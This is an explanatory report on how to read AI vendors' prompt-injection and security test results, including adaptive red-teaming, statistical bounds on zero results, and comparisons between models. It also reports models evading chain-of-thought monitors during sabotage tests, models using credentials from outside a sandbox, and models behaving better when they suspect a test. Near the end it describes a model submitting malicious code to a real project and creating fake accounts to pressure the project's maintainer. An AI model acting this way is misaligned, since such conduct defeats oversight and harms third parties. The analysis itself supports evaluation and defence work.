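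About a year later, ART was no longer much of a challenge for the best models. When Gray Swan tested Opus 4.8 on 19 of the indirect scenarios, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded only 9.6% of the time. This is real progress, since attacks that once worked on nearly every model now mostly fail. But Anthropic acknowledged that the attacks and scenarios dated from an earlier generation of models and had become relatively simple for current ones. It soon stopped reporting the benchmark.

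The same thing happened with Anthropic's own browser test. Attacks on Opus 4.8 had a success rate close to zero in the old automated version. Anthropic then asked professional red teamers to find new attacks in more complex websites, and 31.5% of attempts against the same model succeeded without safeguards. If Anthropic had run only the old version, it could have truthfully reported that almost no browser attacks worked.

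VentureBeat reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in the February 2026 coding test, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. By the time of Opus 4.8, the standard version of the attacker Shade could no longer find successful coding attacks on Anthropic's latest models, so Anthropic and Gray Swan trained a stronger version against Opus 4.6 and other older models. It succeeded in 60% of the coding scenarios for Opus 4.7 and 57.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic warns against comparing these rates with those in earlier system cards, because a higher rate may only mean that the attacker has improved.

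A test that a vendor calls adaptive may have been adapted to a different model from the one on sale. The red teamers who wrote the new browser attacks revised them against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then replayed them against Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the attacks may therefore miss weaknesses that only Opus 4.8 has. VentureBeat attributed the 31.5% result to an attacker that adapted "in real time", which makes the test sound harder for Opus 4.8 than it was. To find out what an attacker could do by studying the new model, a tester has to let the attacker practise on it.

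Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week bug bounty for the Opus 4.8 system card. Expert red teamers competed for prizes by attacking Opus 4.8 and other models in 12 scenarios, without knowing which model they were facing. Each person could submit at most one successful attack per scenario on each model, but could presumably keep trying after a failure. This limit stops one talented attacker from dominating the results. It probably also lowers the success rate per attempt, because a person can add many failures but only one success for each scenario and model.

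There is a good argument that adaptive tests are too harsh on an agent that a company has built for itself and monitors closely. Anthropic calls the assumptions in its own tests "deliberately permissive", since the attacker can practise on the scenarios in the test and gets many tries at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and a hundred failed attempts might alert someone. The argument is weaker for a popular product with standard settings, because an attacker can buy a subscription and practise in private before sending anything to a victim.

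A buyer can use the static result to check whether a model resists well-known attacks and the adaptive result to estimate what a skilled and persistent attacker might manage. If a vendor publishes only a static result, the buyer should assume that the success rate for such an attacker is higher than the published one.

### What vendors disclosed in early 2026

Shortly after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, VentureBeat compared what three vendors had published about their models' security. All three have since released newer models, so the table doesn't cover their latest models and a buyer should check the current cards.

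| Information | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6) | OpenAI (GPT-5.2) | Google (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rates by surface | Yes, from 0% to 78.6% | Benchmark scores only | Relative improvements only |
| Rates for repeated attempts | Yes, from 1 to 200 attempts | No | No |
| Results with safeguards on and off | Yes | No | No |
| Outside red teaming | Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo | More than 400 external testers | The UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode |

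The same model had an attack success rate of 0% in coding and 78.6% in computer use after 200 attempts without safeguards. The rate for computer use was 17.8% after one attempt, and it still reached 57.1% after 200 attempts with safeguards on. The entry for Google is slightly generous because none of the relative figures in the Gemini 3 card measures prompt injection.

VentureBeat repeated the exercise after the Opus 4.8 card came out in May and found that the vendors' figures still couldn't be compared. OpenAI reported one prompt injection score for GPT-5.5, for known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. The model scored 0.963 for robustness, where higher is better, down from 0.998 for an earlier model, GPT-5.4-thinking. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, this small drop means that the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%,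 or about 18-fold.

Google published no attack success rate, but Meta published figures for LlamaFirewall, a set of protections that developers can put around a model. On a public benchmark of 97 tasks, the protections reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. Those figures measure how well the protections worked on that benchmark, not how often an attack would succeed against a particular product built with them.

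Anthropic had the highest attack success rates that VentureBeat found that spring, largely because it tested more surfaces, used stronger attacks and published the results. A buyer who chose the vendor with the lowest published rate, or with no published rate, would be rewarding vendors for testing weakly or not publishing results.

### What a zero shows

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many users of its coding tool, Claude Code. Instead of the user approving each action, a classifier reviews actions and blocks those that look dangerous, while another check looks for malicious instructions in whatever the model reads. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude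 Sonnet 5. None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded.

A zero in a test doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent tests is (1 − r)^n. The usual way to find an upper bound is to look for the rate at which that chance is only 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is called a one-sided 95% upper bound. For large n, it is about 3/n.

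Choosing n is difficult because ten runs of the same scenario may tend to succeed or fail together. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound would be about 0.4% per attempt. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, the bound is about 4.1%, and it applies to the share of similar scenarios that an attacker would break within ten attempts.

| Result | What the tester treats as independent | Upper bound |
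|---|---|---|
| 0 of 720 attempts, Claude Code in auto mode | Every attempt | About 0.4% of attempts |
| 0 of 72 scenarios, the same test | Only the scenarios | About 4.1% of scenarios |
| 0 of 129 scenarios, Opus 5 in the browser with auto mode | Only the scenarios | About 2.3% of scenarios |

Anthropic's browser results suggest that a cautious buyer should count scenarios rather than attempts. Attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios, and without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to work, the attackers would have succeeded at least once in about 40 scenarios. They did so in only 11, so the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios. With auto mode on, they succeeded in none, which gives the bound of 2.3% in the table.

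A 4.1% bound might be good enough for a tool that works on unimportant files. For an agent that can make payments, a buyer might want evidence that attackers could break fewer than one scenario in a thousand. That would take about 3,000 different scenarios without a successful attack, far more than any of the tests described here used. Running the same 72 scenarios hundreds of times wouldn't be a substitute.

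The result is also very little evidence of what auto mode adds. Trajectory Labs ran the attacks against the same Claude models with permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, and the average success rate was only 0.09%, so auto mode had almost nothing left to block. If that average covers the same three models and 720 attempts for each, it means 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. The attackers had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, which is older than the models tested.

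The attacks weren't harmless, though. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, OpenAI's rival coding tool, with its own automatic review on, gave way in 5.83% of attempts, or 42 of 720. With full access and no review, the rate was 19.03%. So the test could detect a weakness when there was one, which makes the zeros for the Claude models more informative than zeros from a test that no model ever fails. (OpenAI released a new version of the review feature before Anthropic published the figures, and Anthropic notes that this could change the result.)

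These upper bounds hold only for attacks like those in the test. They account for chance in which scenarios were chosen, but they can't account for kinds of attack that nobody has tried.

Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* says that in late August an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported that his attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode had succeeded in 3 of 5, 3 of 5 and 4 of 5 runs. With so few runs, a result of 3 in 5 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%, and 4 in 5 with a rate from 28% to more than 99%. Rehberger cautioned that his results represent what a motivated attacker could do and aren't comprehensive.

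The samples are small, but even the lowest of those rates is far above the bounds from the Trajectory Labs test. Both sets of results can be right, because Rehberger's attacks weren't among the 72 scenarios. His figures can't replace Trajectory Labs' zero as an estimate of how often auto mode fails, because he reported attacks he had designed to work, while Trajectory Labs reported an average over a fixed set. A buyer can conclude that auto mode stops many known attacks and that a skilled person can still get past it.

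Anthropic didn't treat the report as a flaw to fix. By Rehberger's account in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the company replied that auto mode was a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee". Anthropic also cautioned, near the end of the article announcing the zero, that auto mode "does not eliminate risk", and recommended that users still review Claude's actions before any high-stakes change to the systems their business runs on.

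## Comparing the new model with the old one and with rivals

"Most secure yet" compares at least two models, and the comparison can mislead even if each model's attack success rate is accurate. In September 2026, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "our most robust model to prompt injection to date". OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) had described Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in nearly the same words in July. A vendor whose models keep improving can say this at every release, so a buyer needs to know how much better the new model is, and against which attacks.

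### What makes a comparison fair

Both models should face the same attacks, with the same number of attempts, the same safeguards and the same grader. The tester should test both models at about the same time and name the exact versions. Nobody should have chosen the attacks for their success against the older model.

Safeguards can greatly change the size of an improvement. OpenAI tested Sol and Astra in simulated offices and counted how often each did something harmful the user hadn't wanted, such as making an unauthorised purchase. Without OpenAI's confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user, the rate fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra, a factor of 5.5. With the policy, which users get by default, it fell from 8.0% to 3.0%, a factor of 2.7. Comparing Sol without the policy to Astra with it would give a factor of more than 6. OpenAI published both pairs,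 so a customer can use the one that matches its own setup.

The exact version matters because vendors update models without renaming them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes a new version of Sol that went into ChatGPT on 6 August, while the coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the August version scored 90.1% for following OpenAI's policy. GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT, had scored 83.9% in its original version and 96.7% after an update in June. A comparison with the original version would have shown an improvement, but OpenAI used the June version, which people were using at the time, and reported a statistically significant regression. It saw no increase in bad answers in its online experiments.

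A buyer should take the old model's score from a table where the vendor also reports the new model's, not from an old system card. OpenAI warns that its graders, test data and policies change over time, so scores from different cards may not be comparable.

Testing only with attacks that beat the old model can make a new model look more secure when it isn't. Suppose two models are equally robust. Of 1,000 attacks, 100 succeed against each model, but only 10 succeed against both. If a tester uses only the 100 attacks that beat the old model, the old model fails 100 times and the new one fails 10 times. The new model looks ten times as robust, but a fresh set of attacks would show no difference.

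The same bias can affect comparisons between vendors. Anthropic warns in its card for Claude Opus 5 that one result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable with the others, because people developed the test's attacks against that model. A tester can avoid the problem by letting attackers practise on each model separately with the same budget, though this costs more and the result depends partly on the attackers' luck.

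### OpenAI's evidence for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI supports its prompt injection claim with two main results. The first comes from GPT-Red, a model that it trained to attack other models. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for making these models fail, for example by getting them to obey a planted instruction, and rewarded the models for resisting and finishing their tasks. OpenAI reports that in tests where GPT-Red hid instructions in material that an agent reads, the share of attacks the agent resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

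Failures therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, which is about 18 times fewer.

The second result comes from Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which replays attacks from public competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded an estimated 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% against Astra, a factor of about 3. Allowing many attempts tends to shrink such ratios, but that explains little of the gap between 3 and 18. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, these figures correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a factor of 3.5.

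| Condition | GPT-Red test | Gray Swan benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Same attacks | Same automated attacker, as far as the card shows | Yes, 1,810 attacks |
| Same number of attempts | Yes, an average per attempt | Yes, 15 per scenario |
| Same safeguards | Not stated | On for Astra; not stated for Sol |
| Same grader | Not stated | Not stated |
| Exact version of Sol | Probably July's | Not stated |
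| Attacks not chosen to beat Sol | Unclear; OpenAI also trained its models against GPT-Red | Probably; the competitions came before Sol's release |

The entry on Sol's version in the GPT-Red test is inferred from the 3.77% failure rate, which matches one that OpenAI published for Sol on 3 August, three days before the newer version came out.

OpenAI used GPT-Red for both training and testing, and Google's automated tests of Gemini 2.5 had the same limitation. Sol's results suggest that this limitation can be serious, even though OpenAI had not trained GPT-5.6 on the test environments. GPT-Red could break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports that Sol became highly resistant after training on its attacks. But that gain barely carried over to Gray Swan's benchmark. In results Anthropic published that July, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol and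 20.8% against GPT-5.5.

Astra improved on both tests, so OpenAI's claim about Astra is better supported than its July claim about Sol. For attacks the model wasn't trained against, threefold is a more sensible estimate of the improvement than eighteenfold.

Even the threefold improvement may not come entirely from the model. OpenAI calls the version of Astra in the Gray Swan test a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" but doesn't say whether Sol had safeguards on. Safeguards alone can make a difference of this size, as they did in Anthropic's coding tests of Opus 4.8. A customer who uses the finished product may not care whether the model or its safeguards stop an attack, but a company that builds its own agent on the model should ask OpenAI how it tested Sol.

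OpenAI also retired two older prompt injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models had "saturated" them, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to tell models apart. That was true of Connectors, on which Sol scored 1.000. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol scored only 0.910 on Search and Function-Calling, so about 9% of those attacks still worked. Astra may have scored close to 100%, which would justify retiring the test, but OpenAI could have shown this by publishing Astra's score.

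OpenAI separately claims that Astra is its most robust frontier model to date against jailbreaks. One of the tests behind this claim has the selection problem described above. OpenAI had automated attackers write prompts to jailbreak past GPT models, then ran those prompts on Sol, GPT-5.5 and Astra. OpenAI says the older models' lower scores are "expected" for this reason. Astra's high refusal rates show that it resists attacks that used to work, but the gap between it and Sol exaggerates the improvement.

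Other parts of the jailbreak testing are more convincing. Half of the prompts in that test came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. In a further test, attackers could read the model's answers and change their approach over several messages. OpenAI hadn't used these attackers in training either, and describes them as quite different from those it had used. Astra did better than earlier models on this test, whereas Sol had done about as well as GPT-5.5 when OpenAI ran the same kind of test in July. This suggests that Astra learned something more general than how to resist one kind of attacker.

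A model can also become harder to attack by refusing more requests. OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra hasn't done this, since it refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors and handled harmful ones more safely.

Astra is probably OpenAI's most robust model so far against prompt injection. The size of the improvement is much less certain, especially for the model without its safeguards.

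### Why figures from two vendors' cards don't match

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results from Gray Swan's IPI benchmark with 15 attempts per scenario, but they report different results for the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer therefore can't assume that the two companies' figures are directly comparable.

| | Anthropic's Opus 5 card (July) | OpenAI's Astra card (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,130, from the first quarter of 2026 | 1,810, from the first quarter and April |
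| Result for GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| Result for the vendor's new model | 2.0% (Opus 5) | 8.5% (Astra) |
| Safeguards on the new model | Off | On |
| Safeguards on Sol | Unknown | Not stated |
| Version of Sol | July | July or August |

The larger set of attacks may be harder. Anthropic used attacks that had worked on many of the competition's target models, while OpenAI describes its set only as "curated". Sol may also have had different safeguards in the two tests, or been a different version. Anthropic reached its rivals' models through their public interfaces, which "may or may not include additional safeguards". Nobody outside the companies can tell how much each difference contributed to the 7-point gap.

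We therefore can't conclude from Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% that Opus 5 is four times as robust. It is a little better to compare each model with Sol, which is in both cards. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 a tenth as often as against Sol in one card, and against Astra about a third as often as against Sol in the other. This suggests that Opus 5 is ahead, but only if it would have kept the same advantage over Sol against the larger set of attacks, which might include some that work especially well on Claude models.

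Comparisons within Anthropic's own table are much safer, because every model faced the same 1,130 attacks. The known difference in conditions favoured the rivals, since they may have had extra safeguards and the Claude models had none. Anthropic also points out that a single attempt worked on Sol 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts worked on Opus 5. Comparing different numbers of attempts is usually a mistake, but here the extra attempts put Opus 5 at a disadvantage, which strengthens the conclusion that it resisted attacks better.

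Repeating a figure doesn't add evidence for it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's paragraph of results with the comment that the chart "is interesting". The numbers come from Anthropic's card, though readers may take their appearance on a respected security blog as confirmation.

### When a difference is too small to rank models

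Anthropic calls Opus 5 the most robust model it evaluated on this benchmark, with a rate of 2.0% against 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5. This ranking is correct for the attacks and scenarios tested, but the benchmark has only 28 scenarios, so the ranking may not hold in new ones.

The standard error measures how much an average would typically vary if testers drew another 28 scenarios of the same kind. It is largest when each scenario either always breaks or never does. For a rate p and n scenarios, this upper limit is:

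√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.02 × 0.98/28) ≈ 0.026

For Opus 5, the standard error could therefore be as large as 2.6 percentage points, which is more than the 2.0% rate. For Mythos 5, it could be 3.0 points. The standard error of the difference between the two rates could be about 4 points, but the measured difference is only 0.6 points.

Adding one scenario could reverse the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5, because the rates are averages over only 28 scenarios. If attackers always beat Opus 5 in the new scenario and never beat Mythos 5, Opus 5's rate would rise from 2.0% to 5.4% and Mythos 5's would fall to 2.5%.

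The difference between Opus 5 and Sol is much stronger evidence. The standard error could be as high as 7.6 points for Sol's rate of 20.0% and about 8 points for the difference between the two models. The observed difference is 18 points, more than twice that. Statisticians commonly treat a difference of about two standard errors as unlikely to be due to chance.

OpenAI's comparison of Sol and Astra is nearly as strong. If OpenAI's version of the benchmark also had 28 scenarios, the 18.5-point difference would be 1.9 times the largest possible standard error. That version probably had more scenarios, since it drew on more than one competition, and a larger number would reduce the error.

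These calculations are cautious because attackers probably succeed some of the time in many scenarios, which makes the true standard errors smaller. Both models also face the same scenarios, so some of the variation in difficulty cancels out when they are compared. Even so, the large number of attacks doesn't make up for the small number of scenarios. A reader who had the results for each scenario could calculate the error of the difference between the models directly.

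### When tests disagree about the best model

Different tests can favour different models, which is a bigger difficulty than chance. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes: the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the GPT-Red results for all three models, which also appear in OpenAI's older test and in Anthropic's Gray Swan results. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, so lower is better.

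| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 3.77% | 3.32% | **2.94%** |
| Search and Function-Calling | 9.0% | **5.4%** | 10.3% |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | **20.0%** | 30.4% | 43.9% |

Each model comes first in one test, and Gray Swan's ranking is the reverse of GPT-Red's. A buyer who saw only the GPT-Red results would choose Luna, which attackers beat most often in Gray Swan's test. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, but the difference between 20.0% and 43.9% is less likely to be.

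Claude models show a similar pattern in Anthropic's results without safeguards and with thinking on. The last three rows give the share of successful attempts.

| Test | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | **2.0%** | 5.9% | 2.6% |
| Coding | 0.56% | **0.31%** | 0.45% |
| Computer use | **0.54%** | 2.25% | 0.82% |
| Browser | 3.70% | **0.93%** | 29.7% |

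When discussing these surfaces, Anthropic calls Opus 5 its "most robust Opus-class model to date". The term "Opus-class" excludes Sonnet 5, which did better in coding and the browser. On this evidence, Sonnet 5 is the better choice for a company that wants a browser agent without Anthropic's safeguards, even though it had the highest rate of the three on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic worded its later claim about Mythos 5.1 more helpfully by naming the benchmark on which that model was the most robust.

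### Regressions behind a favourable summary

Mythos 5's 29.7% in the browser is surprising because Anthropic had recently praised the model's prompt injection results. In the summary of its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said Mythos 5 was "broadly comparable" to two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, when attacked while working as an agent, and that it had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark.

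The same passage gives an example of what "comparable" meant. On coding and computer-use safety tests, Mythos 5 scored between the two earlier models, so it did worse than one of them. A hurried reader would probably remember the record in the passage but not this regression.

Simula, which compared documents but didn't test the models, objected to this kind of presentation in its review of the card. The review lists the increase in compromised safety research, the weaker defence against prompt injection, and a decline in how well Mythos 5 handled the risk of self-harm. The finding about safety research came from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose results Anthropic had included in the card.

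Anthropic did disclose all three regressions, which is how Simula found them, and it mentioned the one on self-harm in the summary. There, Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, the standing instructions for its chat product. That would reassure claude.ai users, but a company that uses the model through the programming interface writes its own instructions and may not benefit from the change.

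The criticism of the summary is fair for prompt injection but less fair for self-harm. Simula's article also needs careful reading, because it reports the sevenfold increase in compromised safety research without giving the starting rate. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and considers the problem common to the industry.

Press reports can leave out even more detail. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on attackers failing in all 129 browser scenarios, but Anthropic got that result only with auto mode on.

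To find regressions, a reader should go through the tables before reading the summary and mark every measure on which the new model did worse than the old one. Phrases such as "broadly comparable", "in line with" and "with the exception of" can point to them. The reader can then ignore regressions that are within the margin of error or don't matter for the planned use. A small decline in refusing hateful images matters little to a company buying an invoice assistant, but a decline in browser security might rule the model out for an agent that books travel.

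OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is favourable, but one of its seven points about Astra is that the model has become harder to monitor. Astra has more control than Sol over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors check, and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. It could sometimes evade the monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. These results come mainly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall. But a company that relies on reading an agent's reasoning to catch mistakes loses some protection by upgrading, even if Astra resists hidden instructions well.

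### A more robust model can carry more risk

The same overview first states that Astra reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest in OpenAI's framework for severe risks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file.

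Astra is also better at refusing to help attackers. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. But the security firm Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model was also much better at carrying out attacks. On a benchmark that uses real software and hardware, Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges and 39% on the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest, "Elite" challenges.

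Multiplying the two rates, as in the invented example for Gemini 3, gives a rough idea of how often a malicious request would end in a working attack:

| Challenges | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 41% × 14% = 5.7% | 8.5% × 63% = 5.4% |
| Hard | 41% × 17% = 7.0% | 8.5% × 39% = 3.3% |

Astra's greater skill cancels nearly all of the gain from its refusals on easy challenges, but the risk on hard ones still falls by about half. The calculation is crude because the two rates come from different tests, and it leaves out the classifiers and account monitoring that OpenAI adds to the product. It may also be biased in Astra's favor. If OpenAI chose the jailbreak requests because they had worked on older models, 41% is too high for Sol. At 30%, Sol's figure for easy challenges would be 4.2%, and Astra would be the riskier model.

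The table also counts all working attacks equally, regardless of how much harm they could cause. An attack that uses a previously unknown flaw in a popular browser could do far more damage than one that uses a flaw most companies have already fixed. OpenAI therefore delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, and limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. It judged that these measures reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model.

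The same reasoning applies to a company whose agent might follow a hidden instruction. Suppose Gray Swan's results hold in practice and attackers succeed against Astra about a third as often as against Sol. The expected loss still rises if each success does more than about three times the damage, either because Astra is more capable or because the company has given it access to more systems. A company that replaces Sol with Astra and gives it access to the payment system at the same time could easily increase its expected loss.

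## Whether test results hold for the released product

Even a fair comparison applies only to the models as the testers ran them. A customer may get a later version, or the same model with different safeguards. The model may also behave differently outside a test, and the test tasks may have little in common with the customer's work.

### The version tested and the version served

On 12 February 2026, Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 works for longer on hard problems. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

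The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety promises, asked Google whether it had published any safety evaluations for the Deep Think upgrade. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the upgrade, and that the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to the evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro.

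Other documents mostly support this account. In *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, Swagath (2026) called the upgraded Deep Think the "technical foundation" of 3.1 Pro. In its index of model cards, Google DeepMind dates the 3.1 Pro card 19 February 2026 and the Gemini 3 Pro card 18 November 2025, so the company doesn't seem to have revised the older card for the upgrade.

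Google's first answer has some basis, though. In the November card, Google DeepMind described Deep Think as "an optional setting" of Gemini 3 Pro, and extra thinking time can raise a score a lot without any change to the model. Some of the gap between 31.1% and 84.6% probably existed before the upgrade, because the lower score is for Gemini 3 Pro without Deep Think. The Midas Project is also a party to the dispute, and Gallagher gives no evidence that the upgraded mode was unsafe. But the framework's promise depends on how much performance improves, not on whether the model has a new name, and an upgrade this strong probably qualified. Google may well have done the tests, but a customer deciding that week whether to use Deep Think had no published results to read.

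Smaller mismatches between the tested and released model are common. METR's (2026) observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 concern an early snapshot and date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released the model. The difference matters little for METR's conclusion that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, because a finished model is seldom less capable than its early versions. It would matter more for a result on prompt injection, because late training can change how readily a model follows instructions it finds in a document.

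Vendors also rely on older model cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card refers readers to the 3.6 Flash card for more on known limitations, and the 3.6 Flash card refers them to the one for 3.5 Flash. This is harmless for a description of method, but test results should come from the model on sale.

A buyer can check the version by comparing the name and date in the card with the model identifier in the vendor's API. If the card names only a family, such as "Gemini 3", the buyer should ask in writing which snapshot the vendor tested and whether the vendor will give notice before changing the snapshot it serves.

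### One model behind different safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, like their 5.2 successors, differed only in their safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that Fable's classifiers screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering before it reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged prompt went to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The programming interface returned a refusal unless the customer had switched on a fallback to Opus 4.8.

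When the testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 with the fallback on, the model scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and came second. When Vals counted refusals as failures, the model scored 55.56% and came 94th. Its score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Most customers would therefore barely notice the classifiers, but a biology company would be buying a very different product from the one ranked second.

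Fallbacks can affect security too, since an attack on a diverted task only has to beat the older model. Suppose hidden instructions work 1% of the time against a new model and 10% of the time against the older one behind it (both figures are invented). Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back on roughly 8% of its tasks. At that share, the customer's overall rate would be:

0.92 × 1% + 0.08 × 10% = 1.7%

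That is nearly double the rate for the new model alone. The customer might not notice the switch, because Claude Code recorded it in a separate log entry and not in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had produced the answer.

Jailbreak results don't carry over from Fable to Mythos either. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but a laboratory with access to Mythos 5.1 can't rely on that finding. A product's name may not show which model it uses. For example, Claude Security, which Anthropic offers to all its Claude Enterprise customers, also runs on Mythos 5.1.

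Anthropic can retune the classifiers without changing the model, as it did to make Fable 5.1 block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 had at launch. A buyer should therefore ask which configuration each result came from, when the vendor last changed the safeguards, what happens to a flagged prompt and where the logs record it.

### Models that suspect a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it identifies a situation as a test, correctly or not. If it behaves well only in those situations, it will look safer to a buyer reading the system card than it is in actual use.

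In November 2026, Anthropic published results that appear to show a large improvement. It placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that this happened in 3.1% of scenarios for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

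The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had meanwhile tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may not have believed this each time it considered it, and AISI's test was different from Anthropic's. But the figure is high enough to raise the question of whether Mythos 5.2 has improved or has become better at spotting tests.

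A short calculation shows how little the 3.1% settles. If a model suspects a test in a share *a* of scenarios, its overall rate of misbehaviour is:

*a* × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it doesn't)

If the 96% also held in Anthropic's sandbox, the published misbehaviour rate of 3.1% would fit two different cases. If suspicion made no difference, the model would misbehave 3.1% of the time whether or not it was suspicious. If suspicion always prevented misbehaviour, all the misbehaviour would come from the remaining 4% of scenarios, and the model would misbehave in about 78% of those.

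A lower share would narrow the range. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on LessWrong, cites a stricter measure from Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. With 43% in place of 96%, the worst case for an unsuspecting model falls from 78% to 5.4%. However, cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

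Some evidence suggests the improvement is real. Test awareness affected Opus 5.5's choices less often than Mythos 5.2's in the audit, yet Opus 5.5 did almost as well in the sandbox. Anthropic also asks Claude, in its constitution, to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training achieved this, suspecting a test would not change the model's behavior, but the instruction is only evidence of what Anthropic wanted.

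*The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports that older Claude models showed unspoken signs of suspecting a test in 16% of safety tests but less than 1% of normal use. If that suspicion restrains a model, customers will rarely get the benefit. Anthropic lists as a limitation in its August 2026 risk report that models may be aware of being tested more often than it believes.

### The July 2026 incident and its replay

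A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

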